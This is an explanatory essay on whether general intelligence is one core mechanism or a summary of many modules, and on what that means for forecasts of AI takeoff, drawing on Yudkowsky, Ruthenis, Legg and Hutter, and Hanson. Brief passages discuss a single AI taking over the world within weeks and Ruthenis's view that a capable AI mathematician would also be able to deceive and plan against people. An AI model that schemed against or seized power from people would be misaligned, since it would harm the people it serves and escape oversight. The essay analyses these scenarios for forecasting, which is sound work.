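# Is general intelligence one basic thing or a summary of many mechanisms, and what does the answer imply for AI forecasts?

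## What it means for intelligence to be basic or a summary

The kind of intelligence that matters to AI forecasters is the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of situations. They ask when machines will match people in this ability, and how long machines will then take to far surpass them, a period they call takeoff. Forecasters often phrase these questions as if intelligence were one quantity that developers increase and the machine then applies to anything from chemistry to persuasion. Critics reply that "intelligence" is only shorthand for many mechanisms.

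In a 2012 post on the discussion site LessWrong, *The Futility of Intelligence*, a contributor called XiXiDu complained that people use the word "intelligence" as an explanation when it explains nothing. One commenter thought the post went too far but was partly right. The commenter wrote that some people dismiss the details because they treat "being smarter" as "an ontologically basic property". The commenter saw it instead as a summary of having got many details right and made them work together. Anyone who has to build an intelligent system must work on those details, because there is nothing else to adjust.

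The commenter held this view tentatively, admitting that the claim was abstract and hard to tie to observations, and that a machine with general learning ability could still transform society. When another reader pressed the point, the commenter asked for "wider error bars on this subject, not a reversal of position". A later comment in the thread includes a guess at what some of the details might be in humans: a slightly larger and more flexible working memory, and interests that lead a person to accumulate useful knowledge over the years. The guess may be wrong, but psychologists can at least measure working memory to check that part of it.

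### Ontologically basic things

Ontology is the philosophical study of what exists. A property is ontologically basic, or primitive, if it has no parts and nothing simpler explains it. An electron's electric charge is a fair candidate because physicists can measure it but know of no smaller things that add up to it.

Readers of LessWrong had probably met the phrase in the writing of the site's founder, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. His *Excluding the Supernatural* (2008) adopts the philosopher Richard Carrier's definition of a supernatural explanation as one that appeals to ontologically basic mental things. Yudkowsky's example is a dryad, or tree spirit, who speaks English and wants to protect her tree. If a microscope showed that she consisted of ordinary particles moving by ordinary laws, she would still talk and guard the tree, but she would no longer be supernatural, because her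 desires could be explained in terms of things that have no desires.

That explanation is a reduction, which means it accounts for a thing in terms of its parts. Reducing a thing doesn't show that it was unreal, though the word "reduction" tends to obscure this.

Yudkowsky also has a theory of why mental words seem simpler than they are. Saying that water "wants" to run downhill sounds simple because the word activates complicated machinery for wanting things that is already in the speaker's brain, and the speaker can't see that machinery. Yudkowsky was writing about gods and spirits, but the point extends easily to "smarter". Most people asked to picture a machine ten times smarter than a person will imagine their own thinking going unusually well, which doesn't explain what would have to be different inside the machine.

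Horsepower gives an everyday case of reduction with no minds in it. It is a rate of work: one horsepower is enough to lift 550 pounds by one foot every second. For an engine the figure follows from two other quantities, the twisting force on the shaft (torque) and the speed at which the shaft turns. With torque in pound-feet and speed in revolutions per minute, the formula is

horsepower = torque × speed ÷ 5,252

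A truck engine that produces 300 pound-feet of torque at 3,500 rpm delivers about 200 horsepower, and so does a sports-car engine that produces 150 pound-feet at 7,000 rpm. A mechanic who takes either engine apart will find pistons, valves and a crankshaft, but no part that is the horsepower. The mechanic can add fifty horsepower only by making specific changes, such as fitting a turbocharger or larger cylinders, and each change has its own cost and limit.

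Horsepower is still real. Buyers use it to compare engines, and it supports sound predictions. Other things equal, a car with 300 horsepower will out-accelerate one with 100. The 2012 comment's claim that the summary evaporates once one looks at the implementation therefore goes slightly too far. The summary is no use to a mechanic, who needs to know what to change, but a buyer can still use it. The buyer does lose detail, because nobody could learn from horsepower alone that the two 200-horsepower engines above would behave quite differently when towing a loaded trailer.

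### Four claims that people run together

The concept of reduction lets us distinguish several things people mean when they say that intelligence is or is not "one thing". Here, a mechanism is a specific process, in a brain or a program, that carries out part of a task.

- Intelligence is primitive. It has no parts, and nothing simpler explains it.
- Intelligence has parts, but one mechanism accounts for most general ability. This is the single-core view.
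- Intelligence is a bundle of abilities that tend to go together, closely enough for people to measure the bundle and extrapolate it. This is the useful-summary view.
- Intelligence is a bundle of abilities that nobody can combine into one ranking without arbitrary choices. This is the no-single-scale view.

These views do not all answer the same question, which is a large part of why the debate keeps returning to the same arguments. The single-core view is about what is inside a mind. It conflicts with the many-modules view, defended by the economist Robin Hanson, that general ability comes from accumulating many mechanisms, each good for some tasks and not others. The useful-summary and no-single-scale views are about measurement, and are compatible with either account of what is inside. Someone can consistently accept a useful scale whether they believe in a single core or in a thousand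 modules, since they may think the same growth in data and computing power improves most of the modules at once. So evidence that test scores rise together does not by itself show that one mechanism produces them, and the scale may still be useful if there are many mechanisms.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) defends the no-single-scale view on philosophical grounds, building on Susan Schneider's criticism of the idea that AI progresses along a line. It treats general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, and denies that this is a unified capacity. AI systems are likely to be "strange" on this view, meaning superhuman in some domains, subhuman in others, and prone even within one domain to mix superhuman insight with errors that few people would make. The paper argues that reducing such a profile to a single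 quantity requires arbitrary choices. This sense of "reduce" differs from the one that applies to the tree spirit, because a person can be certain that every ability in the profile consists of ordinary parts and still deny that the abilities add up to one number.

Physics determines how torque and speed combine to give horsepower, so two engineers who disagree about an engine's horsepower can check their calculations. The comparison with intelligence is weaker here because no law determines how much a gain in chess should count against a gain in translation. Intelligence may be closer to the overall quality of a vehicle, where whether a van ranks above a motorcycle depends on how much weight is given to cargo space and acceleration. Whether this makes a single scale useless depends on how much the rankings change when the weights do, which is an empirical question.

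A more radical option than any of the four is to stop using the concept of intelligence. *Secrets of the eliminati*, another LessWrong essay, notes that people who deny that mental states are fundamental can either reduce them to smaller components or stop talking about them. It illustrates the first choice with an AI that maximises a stated quantity, whose goals are lines in its program. It illustrates the second with a robot that shoots at blue things. The robot's program contains nothing that looks like a goal, and an observer who credits it with one is generalising roughly from its behaviour in limited cases. If intelligence is like the AI's goals, a close enough look inside a system should find it. If it is like the robot's apparent goal, researchers might do better to drop the word and list what a system can do.

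### The charge against forecasters

Hardly anyone who argues about AI openly claims that intelligence is primitive. Some philosophers hold that conscious experience is fundamental, but their claim is about what it is like to have a mind, not about the ability to solve problems. Yudkowsky, whose predictions of very powerful AI have drawn much of the criticism, calls the denial of reduction a confusion. He asks what anyone would expect to observe if a Boeing 747 had a fundamental existence apart from the particles in it, and finds no answer. He concedes that this argument assumes the ordinary scientific picture of the brain, and it will not persuade someone who starts from other premises, but it shows decisively that he does not think intelligence is primitive.

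Even very stark views of general intelligence do not treat it as basic. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, an essay on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that general intelligence is binary: a system either has it or lacks it, and a system's abilities will increase sharply once it has it. But the essay also predicts that a system's "internal dynamics" will change at this threshold, and a thing with internal dynamics has parts. An all-or-nothing ability can still depend on many parts, just as an engine needs a fuel pump to run at all.

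The charge must therefore be that forecasters habitually reason as if general intelligence were one basic thing, even though they would reject that claim if asked. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* describes how this can happen. It treats truly general AI as the most worrying kind, but raises the possibility that people overestimate its probability because the concept is so simple. A speaker can summarize a system's abilities across many domains as "it's intelligent" and then think about one thing instead of dozens.

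The charge of treating intelligence as basic is fair against only some arguments. A forecaster who says that a smarter machine will do better at most office work is using intelligence as a summary, much as a car buyer uses horsepower, and doesn't need to list the mechanisms behind it. A summary isn't enough when the conclusion depends on details it leaves out. Suppose the forecaster adds that the machine, being smarter, will also redesign its own hardware within a week. That claim depends on which abilities improved, whether they include the ones hardware design requires, and what else the work has to wait for. A forecaster who can answer only that the machine is smarter is treating intelligence as basic in practice, whatever they say about its nature.

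### Compact and ensemble intelligence

The remaining disagreement about what is inside a mind concerns how general ability divides up. DragonGod, a pseudonymous LessWrong writer, tried to make this disagreement precise in *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* (2022), a post labelled "exploratory and unconfident". The post uses Yudkowsky's notion of general intelligence as efficient optimisation across domains, where a domain is a set of related problems and an optimiser is any process that finds good solutions to them.

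General intelligence is compact, in DragonGod's sense, if there are algorithms that optimise efficiently across the domains of the real world and are not themselves collections of narrower optimisers. The definition requires efficiency because random search will eventually solve any problem with finitely many candidate answers, and nobody would call it intelligent. Because the definition covers only the real world, a compact algorithm may fail on contrived problems that never come up. On DragonGod's weaker versions of the hypothesis, it need only handle most problems, or the important ones. A blog post, *General Intelligence Is Not an Illusion* (2025), responds to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who had called general intelligence illusory. It distinguishes universality, which is competence at every possible task, from generality, which is the capacity to become competent in new domains by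 learning. People lack universality, but that is not evidence against their generality or the compact hypothesis.

General intelligence is an ensemble if compact algorithms do not exist, are too slow to be useful, or do not cover enough domains. A general system then uses many narrow optimisers, choosing ones that suit the problem or making new ones as needed, and combines their results. Several optimisers may be used in one domain, and some of them may also be used in others.

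A compact algorithm still has steps and working parts, so it is not primitive, but its parts do not specialize in separate domains. An algorithm can also be short to write down without being compact. DragonGod counts AIXI as not compact, although its definition is brief. AIXI is a mathematical ideal of a perfect decision-maker that weighs every hypothesis a computer could express, and no real computer could run it.

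If general intelligence is compact, learning to do better in one domain reliably improves performance in others (an effect called transfer). A better algorithm can then raise ability in nearly every domain at once, so takeoff can be fast. If general intelligence is an ensemble, a system must master most domains one by one. In that case, DragonGod expects takeoff to be considerably slower and thinks abilities far beyond the human level may never be worth the resources they require.

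A reader objected that two categories were too few. One system could apply a single unchanging process to everything, another could have a fixed stock of specialists, and a third could build the specialists it needs as new tasks come along. The reader thought human minds lay somewhere between the second and the third. For many purposes, though, the reader considered it more important to separate the system with a fixed stock from the other two, because it can't learn, or can't learn well, tasks far outside the domains it already covers. The reader also pointed out that transfer has limits even for a perfectly uniform mind. Getting good at chess means learning particular arrangements of pieces, and that knowledge doesn't help with Go, however the mind works.

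DragonGod replied that "ensemble" had always meant the specialist-building kind, and kept the forecast. A system that is better at building specialists learns a new domain sooner, but that doesn't make it more accurate in every domain it already knows.

That difference does affect what to expect, but the answer is closer to the single-core view than it seems. A process that can build a specialist for almost any task is itself a single mechanism that works in every domain. DragonGod suspects that people have something like this, a general layer that handles abstraction, planning and learning new tasks. An ensemble with such a layer fits the single-core view quite well, as long as the core is the part that learns rather than the part that plays chess. Two people can agree that a trained brain uses separate circuits for chess and the piano, and still disagree about whether one process produced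 both.

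## The view that general intelligence has a single core

On the single-core view, people learn new subjects mainly through one process, which builds specialised circuits in the brain. A machine with a good enough version of that process could also learn almost any subject.

### Yudkowsky's definition and the example of humans

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", where optimisation is the ability to steer the future towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, steered the board towards positions that its program counted as wins. Natural selection also optimises, since it produces organisms that reproduce far better than random strings of DNA would.

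Yudkowsky's earlier post *Measuring Optimization Power* shows how to measure this, at least in theory. The measure is the number of outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved, divided by the number of all possible outcomes. This is the probability that a random choice would do at least as well. A random choice would reach the single best of 1,024 outcomes one time in 1,024, but it would land in the top 512 half the time.

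"Cross-domain" separates people from Deep Blue, bees and beavers. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. "Efficient" separates people from natural selection, which also works across many domains but takes far longer and tries far more candidates. A summary of Yudkowsky's original 2008 post, reprinted in *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, describes intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources a system needs, or by the earlier optimisation that went into building it.

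Yudkowsky warns that this definition belongs to his own theory. He compares the situation to early scientists asking why fire is hot. If asked what they mean by "fire", they should point at the bright orange stuff coming out of the sticks, rather than call it the release of phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. Similarly, he is willing to start with intelligence as the "smartish stuff coming out of brains" that can play chess, price bonds and work out gravity from lights in the sky. His definition describes what such stuff achieves and leaves open whether it works by one mechanism or a thousand.

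The case for one mechanism rests mainly on evidence from humans. People prove theorems, build skyscrapers and land probes on Mars, while chimpanzees, our close relatives, do none of these things. None of our distant ancestors had more children because they were good at any of these tasks, so natural selection can't have built a dedicated module for each. The natural explanation is that selection improved something they all use. Defenders of the view add that tasks can share more than they seem to. A blacksmith and a swordfighter both rely on the cerebellum to help correct their movements from moment to moment, but an observer who had never heard of this part of the brain might not guess that the two skills share it.

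This is a strong argument against the idea that each human skill has its own inherited module, but weaker evidence for a single core. Human brains could have gained several improvements over the same few million years, such as better memory, language and more patience for long tasks, and each would help people both prove theorems and build skyscrapers. These tasks may therefore share a dozen mechanisms rather than one.

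### Ruthenis's argument that generality is all or nothing

Thane Ruthenis tried to close that gap in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023). He argues that there is only one way to be generally intelligent, and that a system either has general intelligence or doesn't. He begins with two analogies to make the idea seem less strange.

One analogy is Turing-completeness. A system for manipulating data is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory. Any Turing-complete system can simulate any other, and a system that falls slightly short can't, so an important ability can be all or nothing. The other analogy is probability theory. A few modest requirements on reasoning under uncertainty determine the rules of probability, so every reasoner that meets them follows the same rules, whatever its hardware. Ruthenis notes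 that it doesn't take much to make a system Turing-complete and that the axioms of probability are simple.

He then argues that human intelligence resembles both. People can model any mathematical object, and they can also combine many objects into a new one, as when they think of a mass of traders as a market. The new object follows different rules from its parts, and people can learn those rules too. His stark version of the single-core view depends on reductionism, the premise that no complex thing is ontologically basic. If that is true, mathematics can describe everything, and a mind that can model any mathematical object can in principle understand everything. People do run out of working memory, but Ruthenis treats this as a limit of quantity, which pen and paper can ease.

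Ruthenis next argues that any capable agent must have the same ability. An agent's mind is much smaller than the world that contains it, so the agent has to compress the world rather than store it in full. Regularities in the world make this possible, but they differ between levels, such as particle physics, chemistry and geopolitics. Since an agent can't know what sort of object it will have to model next, it must be able to model any sort. Humans show that this is possible, and Ruthenis concludes that other general intelligences would have to be general in exactly the way humans are.

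Ruthenis describes the core of general intelligence as, among other things, a generator of heuristics, or rules of thumb. In an unfamiliar environment, it quickly finds good ones without much trial and error. He thought the language models of 2023 lacked this ability. If a user tells such a model that a made-up word equals −1 and asks for 3 plus that word, the model answers 2. It has learned something new, but only in a way that its training prepared it for, as if it had one slot for a variable's name and another for its value. Ruthenis imagines a tree of such modules, rising from simple sums to general mathematical reasoning, that can't grow new branches after training. He suggests the models might work this way but doesn't support the idea with measurements of their internals.

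Ruthenis argues that people can share an all-or-nothing core and still differ in obvious ways, because minds can give the core more or less computing power, use it often or rarely, and let instincts override it. For the same reason, a core can form well before its effects show. *Homo sapiens* had a brain of modern size for thousands of years before anyone started a civilisation. In an AI system, the core might at first be weak and seldom used, so older, specialised machinery would still determine nearly everything the system did.

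Ruthenis expects a sharp rise in ability and compares it to grokking, in which training gradually builds machinery inside a network and performance improves abruptly once the machinery is complete. An observer who saw only the system's behaviour would miss the build-up. If developers had already given the system far more computing power than a core needs, the core might go from forming to dominating within a few steps of a single training run.

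The analogy with Turing-completeness supports this view less than it seems to. A 1980s home computer with unlimited memory would be Turing-complete, but it would take far too long to do most of what a brain does, and nobody would call it intelligent. Turing-completeness concerns what a system could compute eventually, whereas Yudkowsky's definition requires efficiency, which comes in degrees. The appeal to pen and paper has the same problem, because someone who needs a million years to model a protein that way hasn't mastered proteins in any useful sense.

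One commenter on Ruthenis's essay drew a different lesson from the fact that very simple systems can be Turing-complete. The commenter suggested that the threshold for general intelligence may also be low, and that neural networks may have crossed it by 1995. In that case, no jump lies ahead, and engineers can learn about powerful systems by studying weaker ones. The commenter added that people once thought planning, strategic games and language needed a general core, but that these abilities turned out to consist of separate parts, like any other technology.

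The commenter also asked what the world would look like if no sharp threshold existed. Ruthenis answered that animals would have much more varied abilities, and that people often couldn't understand them. We would watch octopuses carry out sequences of actions that worked and have no idea why. In fact, people always seem able to work out what an animal is doing. This is some evidence that human understanding is broad, but weaker evidence for a threshold, because seeing why a solution works is usually easier than finding it, and a mind with enough modules might also be able to understand what animals do.

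Even Yudkowsky, whose general outlook Ruthenis shares, sometimes describes possible AI systems as "more general" than people, such as one that could rewrite its own mental routines to write bug-free code. Ruthenis thinks this disagreement is mostly about words, since he would say such a system has the same core with fewer restrictions. Still, Yudkowsky's example shows that someone can believe in a core without believing that generality is all or nothing.

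### A formula for general intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) expresses the idea of general intelligence mathematically. It starts from an informal definition, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and models this as a series of exchanges between an agent and its environment. At each turn the environment sends the agent an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one. A more capable player would also keep track of the results and change the guess if the coins turned out to be biased.

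Their measure adds up how well an agent does in every environment, giving simpler environments more weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, which mathematically is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a similar rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward.
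- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward can never exceed 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it to a chosen computer, called the reference machine.
- Σ means that one adds up the results, and Υ (upsilon) is the total, the agent's universal intelligence.

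Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, so an expected reward of 0.9 there adds about 0.0009 to an agent's score. A perfect result in a 20-bit environment adds less than 0.000001.

Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people who see 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 next. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but it gives 58 next. Both answers fit the evidence, yet intelligence tests count only 10 as correct.

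The measure ranks simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and the machine can do nothing in the others. A crude learner that keeps a table of which action has led to reward after each observation scores higher, because almost every environment has some pattern that the table can capture. An agent that remembers the last two steps scores higher still. Legg and Hutter are unsure how people would score. They suggest that a person's universal intelligence might not be very high compared with that of some learning algorithms, because much of the brain specialises in handling information from human senses.

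AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, gets the highest possible score. Before every action, it considers all the computable environments it might be in, starting with the same weights of 2^(−K) and adjusting them to fit what it has observed. It then works through every possible future and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can do this, because no program can calculate K for every environment, and even if K were known, the search through possible futures would be infeasible. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure itself as only asymptotically computable, which means that a computer can approach the true score but never calculate it exactly, and says that turning it into a practical test is not straightforward.

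Legg and Hutter's formula puts all agents on one scale but sets no conditions on what is inside them, so a thousand modules could earn the same score as a single core. AIXI therefore does not prove that intelligence has one core, even though its single rule yields the best possible score. Legg and Hutter accept that an impossibly large look-up table of prepared answers would be very intelligent if it scored well. They also leave efficiency out of the definition, because a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human merely because its brain was smaller.

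François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, proposed a definition of intelligence that would exclude the look-up table. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that skill at a fixed task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can reach almost any level of skill by building in knowledge or adding training data. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a stated range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from those it has met. If two programs with the same built-in knowledge reach the same standard at a new game, one after twenty games and the other after a million, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

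Legg and Hutter's formula also favours quick learners, because a slow one misses rewards while it learns. But unlike Chollet's definition, it gives an agent full credit for knowledge that its designers built in. Chollet doesn't claim that one mechanism does all the learning. If there is a core, though, his definition comes closer to measuring it, because those who believe in a core think it is what acquires new skills. He designed the ARC puzzles, a test of abstract reasoning for both people and machines, to measure how efficiently they acquire such skills.

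### Can anything be good at learning in general?

A well-known mathematical result seems to rule out general learning ability altogether. David Wolpert proved a version of it, now called a No Free Lunch theorem, in 1996. A very small case is enough to show how it works. Suppose there are two inputs, A and B, and each has the label 0 or 1. A learner sees the label of A and must guess the label of B. There are four possible worlds:

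| Label of A (seen) | Label of B (unseen) | Rule: guess the same label as A | Rule: guess the other label | Rule: always guess 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | right | wrong | right |
| 0 | 1 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | wrong | right | right |
| 1 | 1 | right | wrong | wrong |

Every rule is right in two of the four worlds because, whatever label A has, B is 0 in one of the remaining worlds and 1 in the other. The theorem extends this to any number of inputs. If every possible labeling counts equally, all learning rules have the same average accuracy on inputs they haven't seen.

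The usual reply is that the real world is structured, so the possibilities shouldn't get equal weight. If A and B are photographs of the same animal taken a second apart, and the labels stand for "cat" and "dog", then guessing the same label for both is almost always right. Counting all four worlds equally amounts to assuming that the label of one photograph gives no information about the label of the other, and under that assumption no method can learn to predict one from the other. Ruthenis's claim that the world is full of regularities is a version of this reply. Legg and Hutter build another version into their formula, which covers only computable environments and gives most of the weight to the simple ones.

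The reply successfully defends the idea of general intelligence, but it doesn't prove that a single core exists. A learner succeeds when its assumptions match the structure of its domain. The theorem is compatible with one set of assumptions suiting nearly every domain that people care about, as the single-core view requires. It is also compatible with faces, grammar and chemistry each having their own structure, so that a good learner would need a different set of assumptions for each.

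It also shows that Occam's razor is an assumption about the world, not a law of logic. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports Legg and Hutter's attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for their formula.

### How much depends on the reference machine

Simplicity is also not fully objective, because the shortest description of an environment depends on the reference machine, much as the length of a recipe depends on which dishes the cook already knows. Legg and Hutter point out that any universal computer can imitate any other with a fixed program, so switching machines changes K by at most the length of that program, which they say is small for reasonable machines. But an environment's weight depends exponentially on K, so a difference of 100 bits can change the weight by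 a factor of about 10³⁰. Legg and Hutter concede that the ranking of agents can change with the machine, although they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

Hutter and Jan Leike later proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that AIXI can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score if it is scored with different weights from those it uses itself. With suitably chosen weights, any computable way of behaving, even repeating one action forever, can come arbitrarily close to the highest.

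*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows how AIXI's starting weights can keep it from exploring. The construction begins with any fixed way of behaving, such as always pressing the left button. Each ordinary environment is given a twin that is identical as long as the agent presses left, but that gives no further reward once the agent presses anything else. The twins then get nearly all the weight. AIXI calculates that pressing another button will almost certainly end all future reward, so it keeps pressing left unless it expects very little reward from doing so. Because it never presses another button, it never finds out that the punishment isn't real. Leike and Hutter call such starting weights "bad" because AIXI doesn't explore enough to correct them.

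These examples are rigged with weights that nobody who wanted a sensible measure would choose. They don't show that two ordinary programming languages would rank a person and a chess program differently. But excluding the rigged machines in a principled way requires defining a natural reference machine, and Leike and Hutter describe how to do that as a long-standing open question. Until someone answers it, a score for universal intelligence partly reflects a human judgement about which environments should count most.

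### Simple definitions and efficient mechanisms

AIXI's short definition doesn't show that a working general intelligence would be simple, because a definition can state what counts as success without giving a practical way to achieve it. For example, the instruction "find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is this number" is easy to understand. But when the number is the product of two large primes and has several hundred digits, nobody knows a method that would finish in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

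A real machine must ignore nearly all possible environments and futures, and the main difficulty is deciding which ones. A program that plays Go can ignore moves that strong players would never consider. That shortcut doesn't help predict how a protein folds, because the program must rule out different things for different reasons. A machine could therefore need many modules to supply its shortcuts, even if every module served the same simple goal. The mathematical definition of AIXI doesn't settle whether one set of shortcuts works almost everywhere. The best evidence that one might is still the breadth of human learning, but that evidence is subject to the earlier doubt about how many improvements human brains received.

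Ruthenis cites a similar warning as a reason to doubt that larger language models will become general. He quotes a writer who points out that many algorithms solve AI in theory but would need computers bigger than the universe, and who asks why training on text shouldn't be another of them. The warning is an equally good reason not to infer practical ability from the fact that human thought is Turing-complete.

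### What the view predicts

The single-core view predicts that abilities transfer widely across domains, which researchers can test in people and AI models. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* extends the prediction to domains that are new to the system.

Ruthenis goes further and predicts that some abilities can't be separated. A system that can invent a new field of mathematics must be able to model objects unlike any it has seen before, and he thinks the same ability would let it learn to deceive people and plan against them. If so, nobody can build a brilliant AI mathematician that has no capacity for scheming. The many-modules view suggests that people could build one, or at least that a system's ability to invent mathematics might far exceed its other abilities.

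The jump in ability follows less directly from a single core, because it also requires that the core form late, come together quickly and then gain control of large resources. If developers improve a core gradually, abilities in many domains should rise together but smoothly. A sudden rise across unrelated fields would be good evidence for Ruthenis's version, while a smooth rise would count against it but not against the more general single-core view.

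The absence of a jump is hard to interpret before AI reaches that level. Ruthenis holds that a weak core would be almost invisible from outside. Giving a model a new game wouldn't settle the question either, because the game might be a mixture of games from its training data. But he would accept a system inventing a new field of science on the fly as proof of generality. If an AI system did that after years of steady improvement, with no sharp change in its abilities, it would be strong evidence against his claim about the jump.

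## The view that intelligence is many separate modules

Robin Hanson expects machines to eventually outdo people at nearly every mental task. He doubts that one machine could get there in a single jump, because he doesn't think a mind has a core that could suddenly start working. In his view, a mind's abilities come from many modules, each of which took effort to produce.

### Hanson's argument against a local explosion

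Hanson set out his case in *I Still Don't Get Foom*, a 2014 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. "Foom" is slang for an AI system improving itself so fast that it leaves everyone else behind, an idea Hanson had been debating with Yudkowsky since 2008. The post responds to *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Hanson thought took such an event for granted. In this scenario, which Hanson calls a local explosion, one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources builds a machine so weak that a single person with ordinary tools can usually beat it. Within weeks, the machine is powerful enough to take over the world.

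His argument against this has six steps:

1. Intelligence is the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks.
2. A system that does well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules, and so does a system that innovates well across that range.
3. No single change, such as a better overall design, makes most of those modules much better.
4. So a system can become a far better innovator only if someone improves thousands of modules.
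5. That takes more innovation than a small project can produce in weeks, and the rest of the world is innovating at the same time.
6. So a small project can't suddenly overtake the rest of the world.

Step 1 is a definition. Steps 2, 3 and 5 are empirical claims, and the other two follow if those are true. Hanson moves rather quickly from the definition to the claim that there is "no one place to improve it", because an average can have a single cause. If a school's heating breaks down in January, marks may fall in every subject, and repairing one boiler will bring the average back up. Intelligence lacks such a common cause only if step 3 is true, and the single-core view denies step 3.

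Hanson based step 3 partly on his own experience. In nine years as an AI researcher, until about 1994, he had never seen the choice between reasonable architectures (overall system designs) make a huge difference. Getting many details right mattered more. He also noted that programmers want to write general code that works everywhere but find this hard, so they spend much of their time writing new modules that closely resemble old ones.

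Hanson later gave a longer list of fifteen reasons in his book *The Age of Em*. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reprints the passage. One reason is that brains resemble cities and economies, where a large amount of capable detail matters more than the overall plan. One reader complained that the works Hanson cites support his claims much less strongly than he suggests, and Muehlhauser agreed.

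Step 5 is about economics. Better software makes it easier to write more software, so each improvement can speed up the next. Hanson accepts this but points out that the rest of the world can use better software too. Suppose a project starts with a thousandth of the world's capacity to innovate. If a new tool doubles everyone's capacity, the project's share is still a thousandth. To match the rest of the world, it needs about ten doublings that nobody else shares. It could keep its tools to itself, but Hanson thinks it would then lose the revenue it needs to grow.

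Hanson criticizes the idea of a local explosion by imagining someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming and that it will be powerful and involve iron and coal. This person might picture a blacksmith who forges an industry, waves it about in the town square and commands everyone to bow down. In fact, industry took thousands of inventions, is spread across thousands of places and needs thousands of people to run it.

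Hanson qualified part of this picture in the Overcoming Bias post *AI Risk Again* (2023), granting that the industrial revolution probably did, in a sense, result from a single underlying innovation. If so, the blacksmith was wrong more about who would end up with the power than about how many ideas industry needed, since large parts of the world grew together and no single workshop conquered the rest.

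### Minsky, Vinding and Drexler

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, held a view similar to Hanson's. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he described the mind as made up of many small agents, none of which has a mind of its own.

The philosopher Magnus Vinding goes further than Hanson. In *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"* (2017), he says he could be called an eliminativist about intelligence, because he finds only "a bunch of hacks" and no special ingredient. He sees "tools all the way down", in that RNA is a tool that built DNA, and DNA built brain structures, which are also tools. He thinks progress happens in many small, specialised steps that make one another possible. For instance, better materials help people harvest more energy, which helps them gain knowledge and make still better materials.

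Vinding compares measured intelligence to a country's gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what it produces. GDP is informative and predicts a lot even though it depends on countless things, and nobody fears that it will start growing explosively once it reaches a certain level. But a total with many parts can grow explosively if something speeds up most of them at once. Hanson himself expects that the world economy, which now doubles about every fifteen years, will one day double every few months, most likely because of AI.

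The engineer Eric Drexler applied a similar idea to the design of AI systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argues that general intelligence could take the form of a growing range of AI services rather than a single artificial mind. In one of his examples, a translation service might be better than any human translator and draw on deep knowledge of history and chemistry, but it would only turn one text into another. It wouldn't need the ability to develop new AI systems, because a separate service could do that.

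Drexler claims that the work of an advanced AI can be divided into narrow tasks, while Hanson claims that innovations rarely come in big lumps. Hanson distinguishes these claims in the Overcoming Bias post *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019). Either could be true without the other, since a single large system might still improve by thousands of small steps.

### Does a cheap general theory of intelligence exist?

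Step 3 needs more support than one researcher's experience, and Hanson tried to provide it in the Overcoming Bias post *Irreducible Detail* (2014). He lists five fields that have useful general theories but no cheap way to predict the details:

- **Thermodynamics** predicts some large-scale features of a physical system but implies that precise knowledge of its state is extremely expensive.
- **Finance** theory describes the overall spread of future returns. It also suggests that few people can often predict the return on a specific asset, because the ability would be worth a fortune.
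- **Cryptography** seems to have no general method for breaking every code. Codebreakers need to know a lot about particular codes and their weaknesses.
- **Innovation** drives much of economic growth, but economists don't expect anyone to foresee the details of most inventions cheaply. Anyone who could would make large profits.
- **Ecosystems** contain species that suit their surroundings and one another. Natural selection explains why, but to predict one species in detail, an ecologist must already know much about the others.

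Hanson then adds intelligence to the list. General theories can explain what intelligence is, but he thinks being smart depends mainly on having many tools that are not fully general. These tools often work in our universe but wouldn't work in every possible one. If most of the value comes from accumulating parts that take a lot of resources to develop, there may be no powerful theory that would give its first discoverer an overwhelming lead.

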